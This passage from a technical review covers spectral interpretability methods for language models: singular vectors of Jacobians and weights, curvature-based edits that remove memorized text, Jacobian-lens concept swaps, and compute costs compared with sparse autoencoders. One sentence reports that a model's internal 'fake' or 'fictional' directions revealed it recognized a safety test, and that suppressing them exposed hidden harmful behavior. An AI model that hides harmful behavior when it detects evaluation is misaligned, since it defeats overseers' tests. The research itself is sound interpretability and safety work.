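K-FAC generalized much better than BalancedSubnet to the quotes, which BalancedSubnet had not seen in training. But the SVD did about as well as K-FAC, with slightly lower perplexity, so the edit's success in this model is weak evidence that curvature is the right way to rank components. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the leading singular vectors of the weights may align with the leading eigenvectors of A, but they didn't test this directly. All three methods also needed some memorized examples, since K-FAC and the SVD used them to choose which layers to edit.

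K-FAC had a clearer advantage in other models. The one-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 still reproduced 28 percent of the quotes after the K-FAC edit and 40 percent after the SVD edit, at similar perplexity. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with 86 million weights on data in which 10 percent of the labels were random. Both edits reduced the share of random labels the classifier reproduced from 82 to 3.5 percent. It gave the correct label for 67 percent of those images after the K-FAC edit and 59 percent after the SVD edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67 to 72 percent with K-FAC and to 68 percent with the SVD.

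The K-FAC edit affected some abilities of the 7-billion-weight model far more than others:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

On one math word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also impaired recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on who runs a given company fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on each country's largest city hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues infer that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialized directions that few texts use. Arithmetic problems also activated the low-curvature directions more strongly than ordinary text did, which supports this inference.

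It is less clear that these directions have low curvature, because K-FAC's own error would also rank rarely used components too low. Suppose a component has u·g and v·a both equal to 10 at one position in 10,000, and both zero elsewhere. Its true curvature is the average of (u·g)²(v·a)², which is 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1. K-FAC instead averages (u·g)² and (v·a)² separately, getting 0.01 for each, and multiplies them to get 0.0001. In general, if a component's input and gradient are nonzero only at the same small fraction of positions, K-FAC's estimate is roughly the true curvature times that fraction. A component used only for a few memorized texts could fit this description.

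The ranking may therefore work partly because K-FAC penalizes rare use twice. The edit would still be just as useful, but what we can conclude from it about the loss would change. EK-FAC doesn't have this bias because it measures the curvature along each component directly. Ranking the same components by their corrected eigenvalues would take one more pass over the 20 million tokens, and would show whether the components tied to memorized text still rank lowest.

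## When a computed direction means something

Numerical accuracy and meaning need separate tests. An algorithm can accurately compute a singular vector that doesn't correspond to any concept in the model. It can also return an arbitrary mix of two meaningful directions if their singular values are nearly equal.

### Gaps between singular values

Suppose a computed matrix differs from the true one by an error matrix E, and let ‖E‖ be the largest singular value of E. Wedin's theorem limits how far the leading singular vectors can turn as a result. In the form that Ostrow and colleagues use, the sine of the largest angle between the true and computed spaces of the k leading right singular vectors is at most

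‖E‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖),

provided that the gap σₖ − σₖ₊₁ is larger than ‖E‖. The Davis-Kahan theorem gives a similar bound for the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices such as the Hessian. Since a sine can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound is informative only if the gap is more than twice the error. (For the earlier example with a gap of 0.5 and an error of 0.12, it gives 18 degrees. The 43 degrees quoted there came from a cruder version.)

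If a diagonal matrix has entries 1.00, 0.98 and 0.50, adding a diagonal error matrix with entries −0.02, 0.02 and 0 changes them to 0.98, 1.00 and 0.50. The singular values do not change, but the first singular vector turns by 90 degrees. Other errors no larger than 0.02 can turn it by any smaller angle, also without changing the singular values. An error of 0.02 therefore leaves the first two singular vectors undetermined.

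The plane that contains them is much more stable. The gap between the second and third singular values is 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48, so the same error can tilt the plane by at most 2.5 degrees. If the third singular value were 0.96, the plane would be undetermined too.

For an averaged Jacobian, error can come from the choice of texts and from the part of each Jacobian that is specific to its context, as well as from the algorithm. Ostrow and colleagues model the average as a shared matrix plus a remainder from these context-specific parts, which they assume are no larger than the shared matrix. The remainder is then at most √η times the largest shared singular value, where η measures how much the specific responses of two contexts overlap. If η is 1 percent and the shared singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the remainder can be as large as 0.1. The first computed direction is then within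 14 degrees of the first shared direction, but the bound guarantees nothing about the space spanned by the first two.

A simple check is to compute the average separately on each half of the texts and compare the leading vectors, one by one and as a group. If the vectors agree only as a group, they shouldn't be given individual names.

Sometimes the meaningful object is the whole group of directions. Ostrow and colleagues placed hidden variables on a ring, where describing a position takes a cosine and a sine. In an ideal predictor, the two have equal singular values, so any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane is an equally valid answer. The plane represents the variable, and the software's choice of axes within it is arbitrary.

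Even a well-determined singular vector has no fixed sign, because reversing both the input and the output vector leaves the matrix unchanged. The sign matters when translating a vector into tokens, because a vector and its opposite give different lists. One solution is to choose the sign that gives the input vector a positive dot product with the activation being studied.

### From a strong response to a concept

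The SVD ranks directions by how strongly the network responds to them. Interpreting the leading directions as the model's concepts assumes that a stronger response indicates greater importance and that concepts lie along perpendicular directions. It also assumes that a derivative, which describes very small changes, can describe the much larger differences between activations in real texts.

Of these, the link between size and importance is the easiest to question, because a direction with a large singular value can have little content. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* compares the singular vectors of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases, using the modified Jacobian described in the opening section. For the phrase "To see", Qwen's first left singular vector decodes to "the", "a", "this", "an", "all", "how" and "what", and Llama's gives a similar list. For 21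 of the 100 phrases, the first vector in both models gave common, grammatically likely continuations like these. More specific words tended to appear in later vectors, such as "scenarios" and "worlds" in Qwen's second vector for "To imagine".

In a forum comment on the SVD of weight matrices, Davis Brown reports a similar result for image networks, where the top singular direction was systematically less interpretable than the others. In VGG-16, an image classifier, that direction tended to encode a texture that many classes share, such as fur or hair.

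A direction used for nearly every prediction can fairly be called important, even if it has no specific content. But "important" then means heavily used, so finding the leading directions is of limited help to someone looking for concepts such as deception or a particular city.

The Jacobian also doesn't measure how much the activations vary along each direction. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 10 but activations vary along it with a standard deviation of only 0.01, while another has a singular value of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Typical variation along the first changes the output by 0.1 and along the second by 1, so ranking by singular value puts them in the wrong order. Multiplying the Jacobian by the square root of the activations' covariance matrix before computing the SVD corrects this, because the new singular values measure the response to typical variation.

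The ranking also depends on how the average combines effects at later positions. Effects that alternate in sign from one token to the next have low lag coherence, so a plain average gives their direction a small singular value. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that rotate the effect by a fixed angle per token before averaging. An angle of 180 degrees flips the sign of every second effect, so the alternating effects add up. In their small transformers, each lens gave the most weight to the hidden variables that rotated at the same rate as the lens. They suggest these lenses for finding information that changes from word to word, such as syntax.

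### More concepts than dimensions

Many interpretability researchers think that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, so they can't match all of these directions. The Jacobian lens has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama 2-7B, that is 32,000 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of them can be mutually perpendicular.

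When concept directions overlap, the singular vectors may match none of them. For example, let c₁ and c₂ be unit vectors 60 degrees apart, and suppose a network outputs the dot product of an activation with each. Its Jacobian then has rows c₁ and c₂, and its singular values are 1.22 and 0.71. The first right singular vector lies halfway between c₁ and c₂, and the second points along their difference. The gap between the singular values is wide, so an algorithm will find both vectors accurately, but neither is c₁ or c₂.

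The Jacobian lens avoids this problem by starting from the outputs. Its direction for token q is J̄ᵀw, where w is the token's row of the output vocabulary matrix. Ostrow and colleagues write this as

J̄ᵀw = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ·w) vᵢ,

which is a mixture of right singular vectors. The weight of each one is its singular value times the overlap between its output direction and the token. If the two outputs in the example are two tokens, the lens directions are exactly c₁ and c₂. In terms of singular vectors, c₁ is 0.87 times the first plus 0.50 times the second. The lens and the SVD use the same matrix, but the vocabulary supplies the information that the SVD lacks. The disadvantage is that the lens only has directions for concepts that correspond to a single token, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that many important concepts don't.

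Singular vectors may still match concepts, because one component of a model may use only a few concepts and training may make those few perpendicular. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this in a small model where they could observe the concepts, or features, directly. They decomposed a weight matrix, not a Jacobian. An attention head scores a pair of tokens as rᵀΩs, where r and s are the tokens' activations and Ω is a fixed weight matrix. The derivative of the score with respect to s is Ωᵀr, which changes with r, whereas the singular vectors of Ω are the same for every text.

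In their toy model, activations are sums of features with random strengths. The model has to recover the strengths from the activation, and the head has to attend to a token pair when the first token contains one chosen feature and the second contains another. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed 10 pairs of opposite directions. Adding a head that detected one pair of features made those two features perpendicular to all the others. Ω then had a single large singular value, and its singular vectors pointed along the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and a head that detected 20 pairs, all 40 of the relevant features aligned with singular vectors.

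Franco and colleagues also prove a more general result for a head that detects a single pair. The left singular vector points along C⁻¹x, where x is the feature and C is the sum of yyᵀ over all features y that can appear in the token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, C is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points along x. Otherwise, it generally points in a different direction. If the only two features are the earlier c₁ and c₂, and the head detects c₁, the singular vector is perpendicular to c₂ and 30 degrees away from c₁. It detects c₁ well because c₂ has no effect on it. But the direction that best detects c₁ is not the direction that represents it, so adding the singular vector to an activation would not be the same as adding the concept.

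To see how much this matters in practice, they estimated the unevenness of GPT-2's features from the directions of a sparse autoencoder and made the toy features equally uneven. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, an angle of at most about 41 degrees. Multiplying the singular vectors by C improved the match considerably. When the head had to detect more features than it had dimensions, some features shared singular vectors, but most singular vectors still aligned with a feature.

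These results are good evidence against the claim that singular vectors can never match concepts, but they apply to a single head with a limited function. The Jacobian of the residual stream from the middle of a network to its end combines the effects of many heads and MLP layers, so there is less reason to expect all the concepts involved to have perpendicular directions.

### Singular vectors of weights in real models

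In a real model the features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. The score rᵀΩs is a sum of one term per singular value:

rᵀΩs = Σₖ (r·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·s).

If singular vectors align with features and a head attends to a token because of a few features, then a few terms should account for most of the attention. One test of this used a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The test used heads that earlier research had identified as important for the task, and compared the attended token's score with the average score of the other tokens.

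In Pythia-160M, one to four of the 64 singular vectors in a head of this size were typically enough to reach the full difference, and the number fell during training. GPT-2 also needed few in most cases, averaged over 128 prompts. In a control experiment, randomly rotating Pythia's singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the concentration on a few terms, so the concentration comes from the directions themselves, not from a few large singular values.

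The count of one to four overstates the simplicity somewhat, because counting stops as soon as the chosen terms reach the total. If the terms are 5, −3, 2 and −3, the total is 1. The first term alone exceeds it, so the count is one, even though the other three terms also matter. The rotation test used a measure based on absolute values, which doesn't have this flaw.

In the same experiment, the terms that contributed most to attention often had some of the smallest singular values. This is possible because a term's contribution also depends on how strongly the two activations point along its singular vectors. In those cases, keeping only the directions with the largest singular values would have discarded the terms that contributed most. The evidence supports using singular vectors as candidate directions, but not ranking them by singular value.

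Franco and colleagues did not examine whether the directions in GPT-2 or Pythia had a recognizable meaning. Other research on weights comes closer to that question:

- *Talking Heads*, from 2024, looked for connections between layers in the weights alone, without running the model on any text.
- Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decomposed attention heads and MLP layers, with the bias terms included in the matrices. According to Franco and colleagues, they found several independent computations within one head, which they could switch on or off by intervening along single singular directions.
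- Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, applied the SVD to the MLP weights of GPT-2 models. They pair each singular vector that detects an input pattern with an output vector that it controls, and measure how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction.
- *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses the singular vectors of attention weights in CLIP, a model that links images and text, to find concepts without data and to edit the model by changing singular values.

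The interventions are stronger evidence than the readable word lists because they show that the model's behavior depends on the direction. But this evidence does not necessarily apply to the singular vectors of Jacobians. An MLP's Jacobian is the product of three matrices, which are the output weights, the activation function's slopes for the current text, and the input weights. Its singular vectors can differ from those of either weight matrix, and they change when different neurons become active.

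Researchers have also applied the SVD to derivatives. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) mentions earlier work by Bushnaq and colleagues that decomposed gradients to find directions with few interactions between them. Goodfire's more recent *Interpreting LM Parameters* uses optimization instead of the SVD to divide a model's weights into simple parts, so that ideally any given input needs only a small fraction of them. This directly targets the property researchers want, but it requires training.

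### Exact reconstruction and realistic changes

The Jacobian in *Equivalent Linear Mappings* reproduces the model's output almost perfectly, but this may not settle whether a linear description is adequate. The first version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), applied the method to models of up to 70 billion weights, the largest with its weights rounded to 4 bits. The revised version covers models up to Qwen 3 14B and reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic.

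Golden's method treats some quantities in the network as constants when it takes the derivative. Many models use the activation function x·s(x), where s(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate. For x = −2, the gate is 0.119 and the output is −0.238. With the gate held fixed, the derivative is also 0.119, and multiplying it by −2 gives the output exactly. The method also holds the attention probabilities and the divisor in each normalization step fixed. The network's output then equals a sum over the input tokens, where each term is a matrix multiplied by that token's embedding (its initial vector). Golden calls these matrices the "detached" Jacobian.

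However, the fixed gate poorly predicts the effect of changing x. Raising x from −2 to −1.9 lowers the true output by 0.009, while the fixed gate predicts a rise of 0.012. The ordinary derivative, −0.091, correctly predicts the decrease, but multiplying it by x doesn't reproduce the output. The detached Jacobian thus describes how the output is composed for one text, but predicting how the output responds to small changes requires the ordinary Jacobian.

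The low error also doesn't show that the directions are meaningful, because it follows from algebra. The method would reproduce an untrained network with the same design just as accurately. Golden acknowledges that the matrices are valid only for the exact input and would be very different a short distance away. He argues that language models only receive the embeddings of actual tokens, so the points in between don't matter much. His argument is reasonable for describing one prediction, but not for changing an activation or applying a direction to another text.

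The evidence about whether a direction means something comes from translating singular vectors into tokens. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the left singular vectors translated into words for bridges, highways and places near San Francisco in several families of models. The models tested on this prompt included the 70-billion-weight model. The tokens were unintelligible in early layers, and in Qwen 3 14B clear concepts appeared by layer 25.

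Some of this agreement is built in. Golden measures the effective number of directions by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square. For the first token, this number averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B across the 100 phrases, so one direction accounts for nearly all of the sum. The token's contribution to the output is therefore close to a multiple of the first left singular vector, unless its embedding is almost perpendicular to the first right singular vector. If that token dominates the output, translating the vector into words largely repeats the model's prediction. Words that the model did not predict next, such as "bridge", are more informative, although they may only reflect the prompt.

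Golden also used the detached Jacobian to steer a model's output. He computed it for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied it to the embeddings of a new phrase, and blended the result into the new phrase's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. His three pilot examples suggest that the whole matrix contains information about the steering phrase, but they don't test the singular vectors individually, because the method uses all of them together.

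### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues ran the most thorough causal tests of directions from an averaged Jacobian. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model was about to name soccer, they replaced the soccer direction in its activations with the rugby direction and checked whether its answer changed.

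The swap first finds the numbers a and b for which a·v₁ + b·v₂ is as close as possible to the activation, where v₁ and v₂ are the lens directions for the two words. It then exchanges a and b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so 3v₁ + v₂ plus a remainder becomes v₁ + 3v₂ plus the same remainder. The swap was applied at every token position. Trials used only new words that were outside the model's ten most likely answers before the swap, and a trial counted as a success if the new word reached the top five. The swap succeeded in 88 percent of trials.

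This is useful evidence about derivatives because the linear approximation predicted which word would become more likely, even though the changes were large enough to replace one answer with another and the directions came from an average over unrelated texts. But Gurnee and colleagues recognize that this success partly follows from the definition. A word's lens direction is the one that makes the model more likely to say that word, and the test measures whether the model says it.

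A second experiment tested whether other directions for the same concept would work equally well. It computed a vector for each concept without using the lens, by taking the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. It then split each vector into a lens part, which was the closest combination of 16 lens directions with no negative coefficients, and a remainder. The lens part contained a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's squared length.

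With both parts rescaled to the same length, swaps along the lens part succeeded in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swaps along the remainder. Holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values throughout the network eliminated the remainder's effect, so that small effect had passed through the lens directions.

Because of the rescaling, these numbers compare how effective each part is per unit of length, not how much it contributes in normal use. In the original concept vector, the remainder is almost four times as long as the lens part. A related experiment partly addresses this limitation. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that a thought might have been placed in its activations, added one of the two parts while the model read the user's message, and asked what it noticed. The lens part led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the pure lens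 direction did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength.

Holding the lens coordinates fixed is a less independent test than it seems. They are by definition the main way the model produces the word, so fixing them should keep the word from appearing regardless of what the remainder represents. The remainder may well contain knowledge about the concept that the model uses for something other than naming it.

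Other results are harder to explain by the definition alone. When Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" during the user's message, the model used the word only where it had to say what it had noticed, not at the start of its answer. In safety evaluations, lens directions such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes showed that the model recognized a test, and removing them could bring out hidden harmful behavior. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even without interruptions, and removing the corresponding lens directions undid most of the improvement. In these cases, changing the directions changed the model's behavior, not just whether it produced the words that defined them.

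The lens also misses information that the model uses. One passage required an adjective as its next word. When asked to continue the passage, the model correctly chose "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When the model was asked to name the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage. The model needed grammatical information in both cases, but the lens showed it only when the model would have to name it. If a concept doesn't appear in the lens, that is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

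These success rates can't be credited to individual singular vectors. A swap between two words uses two mixtures of singular vectors, chosen with the help of the vocabulary, and the mixtures could work even if no single vector had a meaning. The rotation control of Franco and colleagues suggests a way to test individual vectors. One could push activations in new texts by a realistic amount along each of the leading 20 right singular vectors of an averaged Jacobian, record how specific and consistent the changes in the output are, and then repeat this with random rotations of the same 20 vectors. If the rotated vectors do just as well, only the space the vectors span is meaningful, and the SVD's choice of axes within it is arbitrary.

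## Whether spectral methods cost less than training sparse dictionaries

Spectral methods are attractive partly because they need no training. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* claims "orders-of-magnitude efficiency gains" over methods that train an auxiliary model, such as a sparse autoencoder. Its evidence comes from GPT-2 models, which have at most 1.5 billion weights. For larger models and other matrices, the saving depends on how much computation the spectral method still needs, how fast that grows with the model, and how often a researcher has to repeat it. It also depends on whether the directions the method finds can replace those learned by a trained dictionary.

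### Computation without training

Llama 3 8B, for example, has eight billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A forward pass takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per weight per token, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token.

For weight matrices, we can easily confirm that spectral methods take less compute than training sparse dictionaries. Each of the model's 32 layers has three MLP matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, and an SVD of one takes roughly 4 × 10¹² operations. Decomposing all 96 takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, as much as running the model on 24,000 tokens.

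Derivatives depend on the text, so they take far more. The standard recipe for the Jacobian lens uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and runs 4,096 backward passes on each. These passes don't need gradients for the weights, so each takes about as many operations as a forward pass. The total is

128,000 × 4,096 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ = 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

about 20,000 times as many as for the weights. In return, the calculation gives the averaged Jacobian of every layer.

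Measuring a model's curvature can take more computation than training it. In their deepest Lanczos runs, Meterez and colleagues computed 1,200 matrix-vector products over 10 million tokens each. If a Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as two gradient passes, one run takes as much as training on 24 billion tokens, which is eight times the 3 billion the model was trained on. An exact product takes about three gradient passes, which would raise the factor to 12. They made 72 such runs across all the matrices, checkpoints, batch sizes and starting vectors, and together these took more than 500 times as much computation as training one model.

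The ratio improves for large models because they train on far more text. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so 24 billion would be less than 0.2 percent of its training, if 1,200 steps and 10 million tokens were still enough. But the run would take 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, about 140 times as many as the averaged Jacobian, and its Lanczos vectors would fill 38 terabytes. A 10-step run would take about 10¹⁹ operations, slightly more than the averaged Jacobian, and return ten Ritz values.

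Kronecker factors require much less computation. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens in their study of memorization. A gradient pass over that much text takes 10¹⁸ operations for an 8-billion-weight model, and accumulating the factors for every layer would roughly double this. Methods that need no training range from 4 × 10¹⁴ to 1.2 × 10²¹ operations on the same model, a factor of three million.

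### What dictionaries cost in practice

Of the documented projects, Gemma Scope, Google's 2024 collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, used the most resources. According to *ICA Lens*, each autoencoder trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the project saved about 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than a fifth of the computation that trained GPT-3. That is roughly 6 × 10²² operations, enough to compute 7,000 averaged Jacobians of an 8-billion-weight model. Larger dictionaries trained on more tokens. According to AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of Google's model card, most dictionaries with 16,384 entries used 4 billion tokens, those with 131,072 used 8 billion, and those with a million used 16 billion.

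*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries at three places in every layer, in two sizes and at two levels of sparsity, for a total of 12 per layer. They then fine-tuned a copy of each for the chat version of the model. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. McDougall and colleagues say that such collections remain costly compared with simpler methods like probing, which trains a small classifier to detect a single concept.

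Smaller groups train dictionaries on far less text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 131,072 entries at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B on 500 million tokens. Each run took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) used the same dictionary size and number of tokens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also on a single GPU. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used a billion tokens for a dictionary half that size. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports runs of only 13 minutes on one H100.

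| Source | Model | Dictionary entries | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aligned Training* | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B | 4,000 to 65,000 | 50 million |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 131,072 | 500 million |
| *Your LLM, Your Style* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 131,072 | 500 million |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 65,536 | 1 billion |
| AlphaNeural | Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | 8 billion |

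Two teams can therefore report costs that differ by a factor of 16 for the same size of dictionary. GPU hours are an even less reliable guide. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) trained one autoencoder on a model with 1.7 billion weights in 116 A100-hours and another on a model with 1.5 billion weights in 352. The autoencoder for the smaller model took about three times as long, even though both used the same 80 gigabytes of text and a dictionary 64 times as large as the model's width.

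### One model, side by side

Producing the activations to train a dictionary at the middle layer of Llama 3 8B takes half a forward pass, or 8 × 10⁹ operations, per token. With 131,072 entries, the encoder and decoder together have 1.07 billion weights. Training them takes about six operations per weight per token, which adds 6.4 × 10⁹ and brings the total to 1.44 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. This comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations for the 8 billion tokens at Google's scale, and about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ for the 500 million at the smaller one.

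For the same layer, the averaged Jacobian takes half of its 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, because the backward passes can stop in the middle of the network. Dictionaries for all 32 layers can share the forward passes, but each still has to train on every token.

| Calculation | Middle layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged Jacobian, 128,000 tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Dictionaries, 500 million tokens | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
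| Dictionaries, 8 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10²¹ |

Performing 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations in twelve hours requires about 170 trillion operations per second, just over half the peak speed of an A100, so the estimate is plausible. At that speed, computing the averaged Jacobian would take 7 hours for the middle layer or 14 for the whole model.

At Google's scale, training the dictionary takes 28 times as much compute as computing the Jacobian, even for a single layer. At the scale of Korznikov and colleagues, it takes only 1.7 times as much, a difference well within the uncertainty of this rough count. The two amounts are close because the dictionary uses about 3,900 times as many tokens, while the Jacobian requires 4,096 backward passes per token.

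Researchers rarely train only one dictionary, because they don't know the best sparsity in advance. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained 36 per model, six levels of sparsity at each of six layers. Sharing activations between dictionaries reduces the computation here too. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B in about 60 hours on two GPUs, with about 500 million tokens per run. If these were at a middle layer, collecting activations separately for each autoencoder would alone have required both GPUs to run at peak speed the whole time, so the autoencoders probably shared them. Training six dictionaries on shared activations at the middle layer of Llama 3 8B would take 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than five times as many as computing the averaged Jacobian.

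The difference in storage is larger. Averaged Jacobians for all 32 layers take up 2.1 gigabytes, and the calculation needs to store only running sums. In 16-bit numbers, the activations for one dictionary take up 4 terabytes at 500 million tokens and 66 terabytes at 8 billion. A team can avoid storing them by generating activations during training, but then it has to run the model again for every later dictionary. It can also store a smaller set of activations and reuse it several times. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) separates the number of different activations from the total number of times training uses them, and estimates how much storage reuse can save for each dictionary size.

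### Wider and deeper models

The averaged Jacobian becomes less competitive as models get wider. With N weights, width d and T_J tokens, it takes 2NdT_J operations. Collecting a dictionary's activations at the middle layer takes NT_D operations for T_D tokens. The number of weights cancels, so the two costs are equal when

d = T_D / (2T_J).

For 8 billion tokens, this gives a width of 31,250, wider than most current models. For 500 million tokens, it gives about 1,950, less than half the width of Llama 3 8B.

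This comparison overstates the Jacobian's relative compute, because it counts the Jacobians of all layers but the activations of only one, and it leaves out the dictionary's own training. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, allows a fairer comparison. It has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so a dictionary 32 times as large as its width would have 524,288 entries. At the middle layer, the averaged Jacobian would take 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations and the dictionary, at 500 million tokens, 2.5 × 10²⁰. This reverses the earlier result, with the Jacobian now taking more than three times as many operations as the dictionary. At 8 billion tokens, the dictionary would still take almost five times as many operations as the Jacobian.

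Depth, however, favours the Jacobians, because one set of backward passes covers every layer, whereas each layer needs its own dictionary. For all 126 layers, the Jacobians would take 1.7 × 10²¹ operations and the 500-million-token dictionaries 6.9 × 10²¹. That is 4 times as many, down from 13 times at 8 billion weights. Dictionaries that span several layers need even more computation. McDougall and colleagues say that in a simple implementation, both the computation and the number of parameters grow with the square of the number of layers, although special software for sparse calculations makes the growth in computation roughly linear.

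Using fewer texts moves the crossover further than any change in the model. In the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens beat older readouts with only 10 texts. Using 10 texts takes 8.4 × 10¹⁶ operations at width 4,096 and moves the crossover with 500 million tokens of activations from 1,950 to 195,000. That is enough texts for someone who only wants to read the top of the lens's list, but estimating individual singular vectors may require many more.

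With random probes, the number of probes needed doesn't grow with the model's width, as long as a few directions dominate the response. Eight probes on each of the 1,000 texts would take 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, including the forward passes, and estimate the mean of JᵀJ at every layer. Training a dictionary for one layer on 500 million tokens would take 400 times as many operations. This estimate can't replace the lens, however, because the lens requires the mean of J.

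For the averaged Jacobian itself, randomized SVD avoids the factor of width. However, it must be run separately for each layer, because the power steps multiply vectors that differ from layer to layer. With the 120 products of the earlier example, covering all 32 layers would take 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly half as many as computing every matrix in full. The ratio is almost the same for the 405-billion-weight model, because its depth has grown along with its width.

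### Paying once, or for every text

A trained dictionary can be applied to any later text. Encoding one activation with a dictionary of 131,072 entries takes about 10⁹ operations, or 7 percent of a forward pass. The averaged Jacobian is also reusable, and applying the lens takes almost exactly as many operations, nearly all of them to multiply by the vocabulary matrix. Continuous monitoring of a model would therefore take about the same amount of compute with either method.

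The spectrum of an individual text, however, has to be computed separately for each text. With 120 products at the middle layer, this takes as much computation as 60 forward passes over the text, about 900 times as much as encoding it with the dictionary. For texts of 128 tokens, the total matches the computation used to train the 500-million-token dictionary after about 59,000 texts, or after 1,700 if every text needs its full Jacobian. Computing individual spectra is practical for studying a few hundred prompts, but takes far too much computation for monitoring everything a model writes.

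Measurements by Ostrow and colleagues showed that the averaged Jacobian can't replace these individual spectra. A dictionary partly avoids this problem because it represents each text with a different selection of entries.

When a developer retrains the model, both the dictionary and the Jacobian need updating. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the dictionaries of the original models, which sped up training. Block power iteration can also start from directions computed for the earlier model, but those directions don't help in computing the full averaged Jacobian.

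A sparse dictionary also takes work after training, because its entries are unlabeled. Labeling them requires collecting examples for each entry and having a person or another language model describe what the examples have in common. The directions of the Jacobian lens don't need this step because each already comes with a token, but singular vectors, like dictionary entries, have no labels.

### What the larger dictionary buys

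If the two methods take about the same amount of compute, the dictionary seems to offer more. Computing the 4,096 right singular vectors of the middle-layer Jacobian takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, while training the dictionary's 131,072 directions takes 7.2 × 10¹⁸, so the Jacobian takes almost 20 times as many operations per direction.

The Jacobian lens narrows the gap because it has one direction for each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, nearly as many as the dictionary has entries. Computing them all from the averaged Jacobian takes one matrix multiplication of about 4 × 10¹² operations. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, relatively few of these directions are strongly active at a time, as with a dictionary. But a dictionary can in principle also find concepts that no single token expresses.

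Counting directions is useful only if training has made most of them meaningful, and Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual benchmarks can show this. They first built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them nevertheless recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features.

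They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with part of each one held at random values. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at their random starting points. In a second, "soft-frozen" baseline, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start. A third fixed the encoder instead. The main results compare the baselines with fully trained autoencoders on four tests:

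| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
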